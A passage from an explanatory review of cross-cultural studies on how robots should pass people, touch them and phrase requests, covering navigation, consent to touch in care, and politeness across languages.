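People treated the delivery robot much as they treated the woman. Most German participants stepped left for Pepper, unlike for the other two, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Only 20 to 31 Germans saw each one, so Pepper's result may well be chance. The keyboard could also have biased people toward the right, since the key for "right" was under the right hand. But that would affect both groups the same way, so it wouldn't explain the difference between them.

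These shares can stand in for p in the payoff table. A delivery robot that always keeps right would match the first choice of 65% of the Germans but only 43% of the people in left-driving countries. Switching it to the left there would raise the match to 57%. That is a worthwhile gain for changing one setting, but the robot and the pedestrian would still have many mismatches to resolve as they get closer. On a real street they would have more information, because they could watch each other move.

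The approaching figure's eye movements changed some of these choices. When its eyes turned to its own left, the share of Germans who stepped left rose from 45% to 59%. In left-driving countries, eyes turned to the right raised the share who stepped right from 37% to 44%. A glance towards the usual side had no measurable effect in Germany, presumably because people already tended to go that way. A glance therefore seems most useful when a robot has to break the local convention, for example to get round a parked bicycle.

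### Bumping into people in the United States and Israel

How much contact people accept when passing may also vary between countries. *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) compared 145 encounters in a hallway at an American university with 100 on a pavement at an Israeli one. No robot took part. In each country, a research assistant from that country walked straight towards a pedestrian and stepped left or right when they were about a metre apart. The assistant sometimes looked in the direction of the step and sometimes in the opposite direction.

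The researchers counted a gentle bump as a full conflict, and brushing past or a sudden sidestep as a partial one. Their percentages work out at about 3 full bumps in the 145 American encounters and 38 in the 100 Israeli ones. Misleading glances made bumps more common, but Israelis bumped into the assistant more often either way:

| Assistant's gaze | United States, full bumps | Israel, full bumps |
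|---|---|---|
| In the direction of the step | 0% of 60 | 23% of 52 |
| In the opposite direction | 3% of 85 | 54% of 48 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that Israeli pedestrians are less averse to contact. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of this size, but the setting might explain some of it. The American experiment took place in an indoor hallway and the Israeli one on a pavement, with different assistants. Crowding may also have differed. In Hart and colleagues' earlier report on the American experiment, 61 of the 116 encounters took place when the hallway was not crowded. The Israeli assistants may also have made less effort to avoid contact than the American ones. If so, the bumps would reflect how two Israelis pass each other, and an Israeli might still give a robot more room.

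The study's claim about passing side is much weaker. Xiao and colleagues infer that keeping right is the default in the United States but not in Israel. In the United States, 46% of encounters led to some conflict when the assistant stepped left and 31% when the assistant stepped right. In Israel the figures were 85% and 80%. But the American difference is not significant at the usual .05 level (a simple test gives a p of about .08), and Hart and colleagues found no significant effect of side in their 116 encounters. With samples this small, the same habit could produce a 15-point gap in one country and a 5-point gap in the other. Israelis also drive on the right, so the pattern in ACME would suggest that they keep right too.

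The Israeli results also contain an inconsistency. About 49 of the 100 encounters had no conflict when sorted by gaze, but only about 18 did when sorted by side. Both breakdowns show 38 full bumps, so the bump count is the safer figure.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that people in Israeli crowds would come closer to a robot developed in the United States than it was designed for, while a robot developed in Israel might seem aggressive to Americans. Hart and colleagues' robot stopped whenever someone came within a metre, and such a robot might hardly move on a busy Israeli pavement. A designer could reduce that buffer but still prevent the robot from bumping into anyone, since people who tolerate a gentle knock from a stranger have not agreed to one from a heavy machine.

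### Stopping is not the same as giving way

When two people meet at a doorway with room for only one, one has to wait while the other goes. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, found that a robot often doesn't settle who goes first by stopping. They analysed six hours of video of cleaning robots in a large European airport. When a robot stopped suddenly, people nearby sometimes stopped too, because they couldn't tell whether it was letting them through or was about to set off again. A robot that halts for safety can look exactly like one that is giving way, so people need some further sign that it will stay put.

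People do much of the yielding. Brown and colleagues summarise observations of commercial robots, mostly delivery robots, in Europe, the United States and South Korea, in which passers-by repeatedly adapted to the robots or cleared a path for them. People evidently do this in more than one country, but these were separate studies of different robots, so they can't show whether South Koreans give way more readily than Americans.

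No published experiment appears to compare countries on whether a robot should wait, squeeze past or ask people to move. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment on 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two participants at a time carried blocks across a space 3.5 metres square while a robot crossed the same floor. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot's software, which predicted people's movements in different ways. People often didn't return the robot's cooperation, which made it perform worse. Making the robot move more efficiently often made people slower or less comfortable.

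The same team published the data from 74 of the participants, and Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Bi3*, report how uncomfortable each version made people, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| How the robot treated people | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 2.79 | 3.12 |
| Assumed they would stand still | 2.73 | 2.42 |
| Assumed they would keep their speed and direction | 2.87 | 2.35 |
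| Predicted their paths with a trained model | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| Planned its path and theirs together | 2.95 | 3.20 |

The software made a noticeable difference in Toulouse and almost none in Michigan, but this is weak evidence that the French care more about how a robot treats them. The Michigan scores come from only 17 people, so each could easily be off by half a point or more. The two sites also used different robots. The one in Michigan weighed 24.5 kg and the one in Toulouse 227 kg, and being ignored by a machine nine times as heavy is more alarming. Stratton and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of culture from that of the robot.

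In Toulouse, the software that planned the robot's and the person's paths together caused about as much discomfort as the version that did not take people into account, although it was designed to be cooperative. Its plans assume that people will do part of the avoiding, so the robot may come too close when they don't. The problem may have been worse because the software updated its plan only 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simplest versions, and because the researchers had switched off its ability to back away.

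### Asking for room

A robot that can't get past people or wait for them to move can ask them to make way. ACME includes recordings of such requests, made by robots that operators in Singapore and Spain steered from a distance. The operators decided when the robots should speak and could play three phrases through a loudspeaker: "Excuse Me", "Please Give Way" and "Attention, Robot Here".

They used the first two in much the same situations, mostly crowded scenes where people blocked the robot's path or it had to pass close to someone. They played "Attention, Robot Here" when someone might not have noticed the robot, such as at a blind corner or when a pedestrian was looking at a phone. That phrase contains no direct request, so it is less assertive than asking people to give way, though it still puts pressure on them to take account of the robot.

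Operators in Singapore played the warning in a wider range of scenes, crowded and uncrowded, than in Spain. Marpally and colleagues connect this with the robot's size. The Singaporean robot had four legs and was at most 40 cm tall, so people in a crowd could easily overlook it, while the Spanish one stood 1.33 metres tall. A taller robot that used the Singaporean timing would probably play the warning more often than necessary.

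The Japanese operators spoke far less often, although the two sites in Japan recorded about nine hours of robot data and the two in Singapore and Spain about ten. The method explains this better than Japanese reserve does. The robots in Japan were shaped like suitcases, and the operators held them as they walked, said "Excuse Me" in their own voices and pressed a button to log it. The operators were good at finding their way through crowds, and passers-by responded mainly to them rather than to the robots.

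Operators in Japan also used "Excuse Me" differently, more as an apology than as a request for room. They often said it when nobody was close to the robot, because they had made someone change course early or had cut between a visitor and an exhibit. Software trained on all the recordings together could learn to say it at moments that make sense for a person with a suitcase but not for a robot on its own.

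Marpally and colleagues analyse when the operators spoke, not whether people moved aside or minded being asked. Their recordings are a reasonable guide to situations where a robot might need to speak, but they don't show that people in Singapore and Spain would welcome the same request.

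## When a robot may touch or be touched

It is usually a mistake for a delivery robot to touch someone just to get past, even if it only taps their elbow after asking for room and getting no answer. But a robot that washes patients or helps them out of bed has to touch them, and some robots are made mainly for people to stroke.

### Four kinds of touch

Chen, King and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, classify touch between people and robots by who starts it (the person, the robot or both at once) and by whether it is required for a task, such as washing, or meant to comfort. Consent works differently in each combination.

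A person who strokes or hugs a robot consents by doing it and can stop at any time. The robot needs permission only if it does something in return. For example, if it closes its arms around someone who has hugged it, she can't easily leave the hug, and she didn't agree to that.

A robot can't wash or lift a patient without touching him. If he refuses, he may have to stay dirty or in bed, so his agreement means little unless someone else could help him instead. His agreement also covers only the task he agreed to, so a robot allowed to wash his arm may not go on to wash his back.

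No task requires a comforting pat on the hand, so a robot can skip it without depriving anyone of care. The robot therefore has little excuse for assuming consent, especially since people who are upset may find it hard to object. It can offer a pat or wait for the person to reach out.

People agree to a handshake by each reaching for the other's hand. But an outstretched hand puts pressure on people who don't shake hands, because ignoring it looks rude. A robot can avoid this by greeting people in words and offering its hand only after they have offered theirs.

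### What people allow one another

For *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships* (2021), Agnieszka Sorokowska and her colleagues asked over 14,000 adults in 45 countries whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, friends and youngest child in the previous week. In every country, participants touched their partners and children most. They often hugged friends but seldom stroked or kissed them.

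According to Sorokowska's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, about 2% of people in Italy, Estonia, Romania, Spain and Mexico had not touched their partner at all that week, compared with almost 16% in the United States, more than 20% in Uganda and 43% in China. People used more kinds of affectionate touch in warmer, less conservative and less religious countries. Within countries, younger people, women and liberals also used more kinds.

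Many of these results fit Hall's contact scheme, but Romanians kept the greatest distance from strangers in the distance survey, and nearly all the Romanians in the touch survey had touched their partner that week. The touch survey didn't cover nurses or strangers, who are more like a care robot than the people it did cover, so a Chinese woman who had not hugged her husband all week might still not object to a robot washing her arm.

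In *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019) asked 386 people in Britain and 255 in Japan to colour in, on an outline of the body, where different people, including strangers, could touch them in everyday situations. The maps from the two countries were similar. Partners could touch almost anywhere, close relatives and friends could touch the head and upper torso, and strangers could touch only the hands. Excluding partners, Japanese participants allowed touch on an average of 17% of the body and British participants on 15%.

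The researchers then tested what predicted the size of the coloured area. How pleasant people found the other person's touch accounted for 11.3% of the variation, the emotional bond for 8.6%, and the country for 0.4%. Mixed backgrounds probably didn't hide a larger difference between the countries, because the researchers excluded Japanese participants who had lived abroad for more than a year and British participants whose first language was not English. About 80% of the variation remained unexplained, so knowing the relationship and the country still leaves much uncertain about any one person.

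However, the 0.4% is for the whole body, where differences between body parts can cancel out. The Japanese were more accepting of touch on the legs and feet, and the British of touch on the hands, arms and face. Robots are most likely to touch hands and arms. Based on the published regression figures, the share of the hand that the British would allow to be touched exceeds the Japanese share by about 0.14 − 0.02b, where b is the strength of the bond from 1 to 10. The gap is about 12 percentage points for a stranger (b = 1) and closes at a bond of about 7. Country therefore seems to matter most for touch by people one barely knows, and a newly delivered robot is probably in much the same position.

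The toucher's sex explained almost ten times as much of the variation in allowed touch as country did. Again leaving out partners, participants allowed women to touch 18% of the body and men 12%. The gap was widest among Japanese women, while Japanese men had no significant preference. These maps can't show whether a robot's female voice or face has a similar effect.

### Touching a robot

The widest comparison of people touching a robot involves Paro, a Japanese robot modelled on a baby harp seal, with white fur over touch sensors. Shibata (2008) and three co-authors, in *Tabulation and Analysis of Questionnaire Results*, used forms that visitors filled in at exhibitions in seven countries between 2000 and 2006. Visitors handled Paro freely and then rated it on 13 points, from 1 to 5. The analysis used the complete forms:

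| Country | Complete forms |
|---|---|
| Japan | 641 |
| United Kingdom | 320 |
| South Korea | 118 |
| Sweden | 111 |
| Brunei | 83 |
| Italy | 76 |
| United States | 70 |

Ratings were high and very similar in all seven countries, especially for "Cute", "I want to pet it" and "Like". Visitors mostly stroked the robot, and some women hugged it. The researchers saw no big differences between countries in how people handled it.

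Shibata and his colleagues did find a difference when they grouped answers that tended to rise and fall together. British, Swedish and Italian visitors scored higher on a group that included "Natural", "Relaxing" and "Feels good to the touch". Japanese and Korean visitors scored higher on one that included "Cute", "I want to pet it" and "I want to talk to it". Visitors in Brunei and the United States scored high on both. The researchers concluded that Europeans might take to Paro as therapy, while the Japanese and Koreans might take to it more as a pet.

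The data don't fully support that conclusion. The paper suggests that Europeans were less keen to talk to Paro because it didn't understand their languages, which would also have lowered their score on the second group. Women and people who liked animals also gave higher scores, and the country averages aren't adjusted for how many of each came to the exhibitions. The scores also don't show that either region was keener on touch, since Europeans scored higher on the group with "Feels good to the touch" and the Japanese and Koreans scored higher on the one with "I want to pet it".

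The study's main limitation is that it surveyed only people who had gone to an exhibition, chosen to handle a furry robot and agreed to fill in a form about it. The study is good evidence that willing visitors in seven countries enjoyed stroking Paro, but it can't show what share of each population would be willing.

#### An android that asked people to touch its hand

*Perception of an Android Robot in Japan and Australia* (Haring, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2014) came close to comparing touch directly. In the study, 56 people at an Australian university and 55 at universities in Tokyo interacted with Actroid-F, a robot built to look like a Japanese woman. In each of three tasks, participants placed a chair where they wanted to sit. The robot then asked them to move a box in the first two tasks and to touch its hand in the third.

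The paper reports no results for the touch itself, such as how many people hesitated or refused. It gives only the distance to the chair, which the researchers measured before the robot asked for the touch. The Japanese sat closer with each session, at 128, 120 and 116 cm, while the Australians stayed at 122 to 124 cm. The Japanese were therefore slightly farther away than the Australians in the first session but slightly closer from the second, which is a reason to distrust any comparison based on a first meeting.

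The Australians liked the android more than the Japanese did and entrusted it with more money in an economic game, but they felt less safe with it. Their greater liking suggests they would be more willing to touch the robot, while their lower sense of safety suggests the opposite, so the ratings don't show which group would accept touch more readily either. The groups also differed in age, averaging 29 in Australia and 23 in Japan.

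#### The last 20 centimetres

*How should a Robot React before People's Touch?* (Shiomi, Shatani, Minato and Ishiguro, 2018) measured how close people let a hand come to their face before they wanted it to stop. In 40 pairings of young Japanese adults, one person slowly reached towards the other's face, and the other clicked a mouse when they wanted the hand to stop. The average distance was 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 8.5 cm. The direction of the hand made almost no difference.

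The researchers then programmed ERICA, an android that looks like a young woman, to turn and look at anyone who reached for its face. It reacted when the hand was 45 cm away, when it was 20 cm away, or only when touched. Thirty people tried all three versions and rated the 20 cm reaction as the most natural and human-like. A robot that ignores a hand until contact seems odd, at least when it looks human. Shiomi and colleagues tested only one android, in Japan, and expect that the best distance could differ for simpler robots and in other cultures.

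The first part of the study also offers a rough guide for a robot that reaches toward a person. A robot hand that paused 20 cm from someone's face would already be too close for about half of people like the participants. If the distances follow a bell curve, a pause at 37 cm would suit about 97% of them. These figures are for human hands and young faces, so they are only a starting point for tests with a robot.

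Sex may also have mattered. People stopped a hand of the opposite sex at about 22.7 cm and one of their own sex at about 17.3 cm. With only ten pairings of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 11 cm, so there may be no difference or quite a large one.

### When the robot does the touching

Chen and colleagues tested whether a robot's apparent purpose changes how people feel about the same touch. Cody, a wheeled robot with two arms, played a nurse for 56 people at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It took about seven seconds to reach out and lower a towel-covered hand onto each participant's forearm. It then wiped 14 cm one way and 14 cm back, pressing about as hard as a 250-gram weight would.

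The robot Cody told half the participants that it was going to clean their arm, or had just cleaned it. It told the other half that the touch was meant to comfort them. The movement was identical, but more people in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them. Everyone still let it touch them a second time. Charles Kemp, one of the researchers, argued in Georgia Tech's account of the study that robots need to communicate their intentions as well as be safe and effective.

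People's experience with human nurses may help explain the result. Chen and colleagues cite research in a hospice where 95% of observed touches served a task, and patients felt comfortable only with task-related touches on the arm or shoulder. People may accept a nurse wiping them because they know what it is for, but wonder what a comforting touch from a machine could mean.

Cody explained the touch beforehand to half of each group and only afterwards to the other half. Unexpectedly, those who heard the explanation beforehand responded less favourably. The voice may have startled them, and the slow reach may have been enough warning. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* adds that people read meaning into a robot's motor noise whether or not its designers intended any.

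The experiment with Cody doesn't count against asking permission, because Cody announced what it would do without asking a question people could answer with "no". The participants had also all agreed to take part in an experiment with a robot nurse, unlike a patient who wakes to find a robot reaching for her arm.

Other experiments give a better picture of comforting touch. BBC Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat* describes a German study in which 48 students had a counselling conversation with a Nao, the small humanoid from the Arab–German distance experiment. The robot patted some students on the hand three times and only moved its hand towards the others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humans Touching Robots Report Better Emotional State, New Study Finds*, apparently about the same experiment, reports that the students the robot touched were in a better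 emotional state. *Comforting touch in human-robot interaction*, by Valori, Fan and colleagues, summarises earlier findings that people trust a robot more when it touches them, if they find the contact appropriate, but that its touch is less pleasant than a person's.

These studies can't show that Americans dislike comforting touch more than Germans or Japanese do, because the robot, the body part and the situation all changed along with the country. The American participants lay still while a robot nurse wiped their arm, and the Germans were talking to a knee-high robot counsellor. Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment by a Japanese team, Nakagawa and colleagues, in which people kept at a dull task for longer when a robot stroked their hand, and found the robot friendlier.

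### Comparing countries on robot touch

In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) presented the same touches to people from two countries, but only as written descriptions. Three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, described ways of expressing 12 emotions by touching a bare forearm. They wrote some descriptions for a Chinese setting, some for a Belgian one and some with no culture specified. The Belgian version of anger, for example, was a swift slap on the back of the hand, and the Chinese version was a quick, firm drag down the arm.

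The readers were 36 Chinese people, 36 Belgians and 18 people with no specified background. Each read 36 descriptions, guessed the emotion and judged whether the touch was appropriate. In both the Chinese and Belgian groups, half read descriptions written for their own culture and half read those written for the other.

| Readers | Descriptions written for | Emotions recognised above chance, out of 12 |
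|---|---|---|
| Chinese | China | 6 |
| Belgian | China | 1 |
| Belgian | Belgium | 6 |
| Chinese | Belgium | 2 |
| Unspecified | No culture | 6 |

Both groups also judged more touches inappropriate when the models had written them for the other culture. If Belgians were simply stricter about touch, they would have been the stricter group for both sets of descriptions.

The evidence is limited. Only 18 people read each combination, and the statistical tests treat one person's 36 judgements as if they came from 36 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The descriptions also reflect the models' associations with China and Belgium, which may be partly stereotype. And a reader who accepts the description "a firm grip on the wrist" might pull away from an actual grip.

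The table's bottom row, which may matter most to a designer, shows that culturally neutral descriptions were as recognisable to their readers as tailored ones were to theirs. Tailoring a description to the wrong culture clearly made it less recognisable, but it is uncertain whether tailoring to the right one helped, because no Chinese or Belgian group read the neutral versions.

Chinese readers of the Chinese descriptions were also more likely to judge touch "inappropriate" when the robot touched a person (29% of judgements) than when a person touched the robot (12%). People who rate stroking Paro highly may therefore not welcome a robot stroking them.

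No published experiment appears to have compared how people in different countries react when a robot touches them, whether to wash, lift, comfort or hug them or to shake their hand. *Not that uncanny after all* mentions a robot that adapted its choice of greeting between Japan and Germany, but the choice of greeting does not show how people feel when a robot takes their hand.

### Holding a patient's arm

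No published study appears to have tested how people whose traditions restrict touch respond to a robot's grip. Staff therefore have no research to consult when a care robot has to hold such a patient's forearm still while a nurse changes a dressing. The patient's tradition might forbid men outside her family to touch her, or it might restrict touch by any stranger.

The staff can first check whether the robot needs to hold the patient's arm. A padded rest might keep it still, or a relative or a female nurse might hold it. If one of these works equally well, the staff can offer it without deciding what her tradition implies about machines.

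If a robot would change a patient's dressing better, staff have to ask her whether her rule about touch covers it. She might regard the robot as equipment. Chen and colleagues point out that people let automatic blood-pressure cuffs squeeze their arms without attributing any intention to them. She might instead think of it as a stranger, or as the hand of whoever controls it, in which case she needs to know if a man is steering it from another room. A female voice doesn't settle the matter, because her rule may concern who is responsible for the touch. She may also want to ask a religious adviser or a relative, so staff should raise the question well before the dressing is due.

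The body maps can't show whether a particular patient would accept a touch on the forearm. On average, British and Japanese participants let strangers touch only their hands, so a stranger touching the forearm would be out of bounds in everyday life. Yet people in both countries let nurses hold their arms, because care changes what is acceptable. A patient with a strict rule about touch may or may not make the same exception. Her nationality, name or clothes are a poor basis for guessing, since people in the same tradition differ in how they apply it.

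If she agrees, she should be agreeing to a specific touch. She can be told that the robot will hold her left forearm for about two minutes, and asked whether she would like a cloth between its hand and her skin. The robot should say what the grip is for, and it should not add a reassuring pat, because she did not agree to one. Before it starts, she should try the word or movement that makes it let go. If a sudden release could hurt her, a person she accepts has to stand ready to take over holding her arm.

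The robot should keep its hand away from the patient's arm until she has said whether it may touch her. If she refuses, she still needs the dressing changed, so staff have to find a person whose touch she accepts before the wait makes her give in.

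## Politeness and indirect speech

A robot has to choose its words whether it is asking to hold a patient's arm or only reminding her to take a tablet. Researchers who study this choice usually start from a theory of how people talk to one another that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and expanded in 1987.

### Why people soften requests

Brown and Levinson's central idea is "face", the public standing that everyone wants to keep. People want others to leave them free to act, and they also want others to think well of them. A request threatens their freedom because it presses them to do something, and it can threaten their standing if it implies that they are careless or unimportant. Speakers therefore soften requests, and they do so more when the threat is greater. Brown and Levinson add up the threat W like this:

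W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the request is in their culture. When W is low, people give a bare order. As W rises, they move to friendly wording that stresses what they have in common with the listener, then to apologetic or tentative wording, then to hints, and finally to not asking at all.

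Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5, and a nurse who has known a patient for years reminds her to take her medicine. D and P might both be 1 and R might be 2, for a total of 4. If a robot that arrived this morning gives the reminder, R is still 2, but D might be 5. If the patient thinks of the robot as a servant, P might also be 5, for a total of 12. Under the theory, the robot then needs to word the same reminder much more carefully. These numbers are invented, and Brown and Levinson gave no procedure for measuring the factors.

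Culture can change all three factors, but P is the hardest to determine for a robot. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) note that earlier researchers have described the human-robot relationship as unequal, and that some have questioned whether robots should use human politeness strategies at all.

### The objection from Japanese and Korean

In the late 1980s, the linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that the theory fits Japanese poorly. Japanese speakers have to choose a level of respect, marked by word forms called honorifics, even when they aren't asking for anything. Korean works in a similar way. A Korean who remarks that it is raining says *bi-ga wa* to a close friend and *bi-ga omnida* to a superior on a formal occasion. The remark doesn't impose on anyone, so according to the critics, the speaker is following a social rule rather than softening a request.

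Defenders of the theory reply that W can be high even when R is almost zero, because D and P still count. Talking to a superior as if she were a close friend would threaten her standing whatever the topic, and honorifics are the conventional way to avoid this. Speakers also change honorific level on purpose, for example to flatter someone or start a quarrel, which is hard to explain if they are only following a rule.

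The reply gives a plausible reason for honorifics to exist, but it doesn't support the idea that more polite speech is less direct. *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness*, which analyses requests from 50 native Korean speakers, notes that English-speaking researchers have claimed that indirectness and politeness go together everywhere, while many studies of other languages have argued otherwise. Koreans do use indirectness to be polite, but honorifics give them a separate way to do it.

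### Asking someone to take medicine

Coelho et al. (2026), who studied how German speakers make requests to a robot arm and to a person, use a scale that runs from direct orders such as "Move your car" to hints such as "We don't want any crowding." They draw on the work of Shoshana Blum-Kulka, who saw politeness as a balance between making a request clear and not forcing it on the listener. A care robot could ask a patient to take her medicine in at least three ways:

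| Form | Wording | What it assumes about rank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | "Take your medicine." | The robot may tell her what to do, as a nurse or parent might |
| Hint | "It's eight o'clock, and your tablets are on the table." | Neither side openly ranks above the other, though she may hear an order if she thinks the robot is in charge |
| Deferential form | "I'm sorry to trouble you, but would you mind taking your medicine now?" | The robot ranks below her and needs her permission to interrupt |

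The order may sound bossy, although a patient who thinks of the robot as an alarm clock may not mind. The hint is easy to miss, especially for someone who is confused or hard of hearing. The deferential form makes taking the tablet sound like a favour to the robot and may make a necessary dose sound optional.

In Korean, the robot can be direct and respectful at once:

| | Plain form, as to a child or close friend | Honorific form |
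|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | *Yak meogeo* ("Take your medicine") | *Yak deuseyo* ("Take your medicine") |
| **Hint** | *Yak meogeul sigan-iya* ("It's time to take your medicine") | *Yak deusil sigan-imnida* ("It's time to take your medicine") |

An elderly patient could easily take offence at a hint in plain speech but find a direct order with honorifics normal. A programmer who wanted to make the robot more polite would therefore need to change its use of honorifics rather than make it less direct.

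Direct and formal wording may suit robots in English as well. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) tested how a robot should word a refusal to follow an instruction. People judged direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language. Because the comparison combined directness with formality, it doesn't show which of them people liked.

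### Implicit and explicit recommendations

*Effects of communication style and culture on ability to accept recommendations from robots* (Rau, Li and Li, 2009) is the best-known comparison of direct and indirect robot speech. The researchers tested 16 Chinese and 16 German participants, with average ages of 22 and 25, using a robot built from a Lego NXT kit. The robot made recommendations either explicitly or implicitly. In an invented example, "Choose the blue one" is explicit and "Many people find the blue one comfortable" is implicit. The researchers also examined the effect of the language the robot spoke.

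According to Lim and colleagues' summary of the results, the Chinese participants preferred the implicit style more strongly than the Germans did. The Chinese participants also found the robots more likeable, trustworthy and credible, and were more likely to accept implicit recommendations.

Lim and colleagues report the direction of these differences but not their size. Any estimate of the size would be imprecise because each group had 16 people. The 95% confidence interval for a simple difference between the two averages would extend about 0.7 standard deviations either way, so a real but moderate difference could look very large or disappear.

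The Chinese participants also gave higher ratings, so they might have accepted more advice in either style simply because they liked the robots more. The evidence for a cultural preference for indirectness would be much stronger if the gap between the groups shrank or reversed when the robot was explicit, but Lim and colleagues don't report whether it did.

Extending the result to East Asians in general would also be a mistake. In *First order and second order indirectness in Korean and Chinese*, Chen and Wang (2021) point out that East Asian communities are often labelled as indirect compared with Western ones. They distinguish between what Korean and Chinese speakers understand by indirectness and how indirectly they speak. A Chinese listener may not find a robot's speech implicit even if a German researcher would.

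Sanoubari and Young's later study, *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, is more directly relevant to the medicine robot. They showed Indian and American online workers a short video of three humanoid robots and asked how suitable the robots were for a range of tasks. They found an association between culture and preferred communication style for the care of older adults. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks they tested, because with ten independent tasks and the usual .05 threshold, at least one false association would turn up about 40% of the time.

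### A receptionist that doesn't know the answer

In *Marhaba, how may I help you?*, Salem, Ziadee and Sakr (2014) varied how a robot receptionist in Qatar delivered bad news. The robot was a mannequin's torso with a screen for a head. When it couldn't answer a question, it either said so directly or softened the message, for example by saying "I am sorry but I don't know." The participants were 48 native Arabic speakers and 44 native English speakers, aged 18 to 70.

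According to Lim and colleagues, the Arabic speakers preferred the robot that apologised. Compared with the English speakers, they also rated it as warmer and closer to them, and accepted it as a member of their group. Lim and colleagues again give no effect sizes.

This sample is nearly three times as large as Rau's, but testing the cultural claim takes a lot of data. Arabic and English speakers may both like the apology, so the researchers have to compare how much it improved the ratings in each group. If half of each group met each version, the 95% confidence interval for that comparison extends about 0.8 standard deviations either way, so only a very large difference between the groups in the effect of politeness would stand out clearly.

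In an earlier experiment with a receptionist robot, the same team (Salem, Ziadee and Sakr, 2013) found that the type of interaction affected people's view of the robot more than its politeness did. An apology may therefore matter a lot when a robot fails to answer but very little when it gives directions.

Lim and colleagues also report that politeness seemed to make participants' recall less accurate. This is harmless when a visitor forgets exactly how a receptionist said "I don't know", but a patient who remembers a medicine robot's apology and forgets the dose could come to harm. Anyone who gives such a robot polite wording should check what patients remember afterwards.

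### What people say to a robot

The comparison of Korea and the United States is about how people speak to robots, not how they want robots to speak to them. *Cultural Differences in Indirect Speech Act Use and Politeness in Human-Robot Interaction* (Seok, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) tested only native Korean speakers. It repeated an English-language experiment from *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018) and compared the two sets of results.

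Williams and colleagues recruited 49 people aged 19 to 69, online and through fliers near a university campus. Each gave three orders to an iRobot Create, a low wheeled robot that a hidden operator controlled. About half played restaurant customers and ordered three courses. The others told the robot to knock down three towers of cans, a task with no established etiquette.

The robot understood indirect requests from half the participants but took those from the other half literally. If someone in the second group asked "Could you knock down the red tower?", it answered that it could and asked for a command. If someone said "I need a salad", it thanked them for sharing an interesting fact.

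On average, 46% of a participant's requests were indirect. The figure was 75% in the restaurant task and 16% in the tower task, a significant difference within the same population. Many people kept making indirect requests even after the robot failed to understand them.

Seok and colleagues found that Korean speakers rarely made indirect requests. They more often used honorifics, and did so more in the situation with established manners than in the other one. The situation therefore affected different features of speech in the two languages.

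The difference in indirectness depends partly on what the researchers counted. Williams and colleagues classed "I'll have a salad" as indirect because it is literally a statement about the future, but it is the normal way to order in an American restaurant. A Korean customer would normally say *saelleodeu juseyo*, which is literally a command to give her a salad, with an honorific ending. Both customers are being ordinarily polite, but only the American's request is counted as indirect. The result is therefore good evidence that a robot needs different software to understand polite requests in the two languages, but poor evidence that Koreans are blunter with robots. A precise gap in percentage points wouldn't change this, since it would also include differences between the two samples and experiments.

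The way people speak to a robot doesn't show how they want it to reply. Korean speakers of different rank don't have to use the same forms with each other, so an older woman might speak to a robot in plain forms and still expect honorifics back.

### Separating language from culture

Participants in all three comparisons differed in language as well as culture. If Arabic speakers liked an apology more, they may have cared more about apologies, or the Arabic apology may have been warmer than the English one. A speech synthesiser that sounded more natural in one language could have the same effect.

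Researchers can separate these influences by keeping the language constant and changing the manners. Lim and colleagues describe an experiment that Makatchev and colleagues ran in Doha with a receptionist robot called Hala. The robot followed either Arabic or American conventions when it greeted people, disagreed with them and handled its own failures. Makatchev's team tested 13 native speakers of Arabic and 17 of American English, and found no evidence that people favoured a robot like themselves. With only 30 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate preference.

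Researchers could also randomly assign bilingual people to hear the robot speak one of their languages. If Arabic speakers valued the apology just as much in English, its appeal wouldn't depend on the Arabic wording. A difference would be harder to interpret, because people may also switch manners when they switch languages.

Comparing groups within a country removes some differences, such as national news coverage of robots. In *Exploring the influence of culture and gender on older adults' perception* (Kumar, Halloun and colleagues, 2022), older Jewish and Arab people in Israel met polite and impolite versions of robots that didn't look human. Jewish and Arab Israelis usually have different first languages, so this design still doesn't fully separate language from culture. The polite robots followed three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options and be friendly.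 Giving options would need care with medicine, because skipping a dose may not be safe.

#### Why translation doesn't solve the problem

Researchers often check a translation by asking a second translator to translate it back into the original language. This can catch errors of meaning but miss errors of politeness. "Take your tablets" could become *Nimm deine Tabletten* in German, which suits a child or a close friend, or *Nehmen Sie Ihre Tabletten*, which suits an adult stranger. Both translate back to "Take your tablets," so the check would miss the error if a robot addressed every German patient like a child.

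Translators of an English script have to add information about rank that the English lacks. Researchers can check the result by asking native speakers how polite each version sounds coming from a robot in that job. They then have to decide whether to match the versions on literal wording or on these politeness ratings. Matching the wording tests what happens when a company translates its product word for word, but one group may hear a more polite robot than the other. Matching the ratings tests whether people respond differently to the same level of politeness, but one group may hear an order and the other a hint.

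### British, American and Australian English

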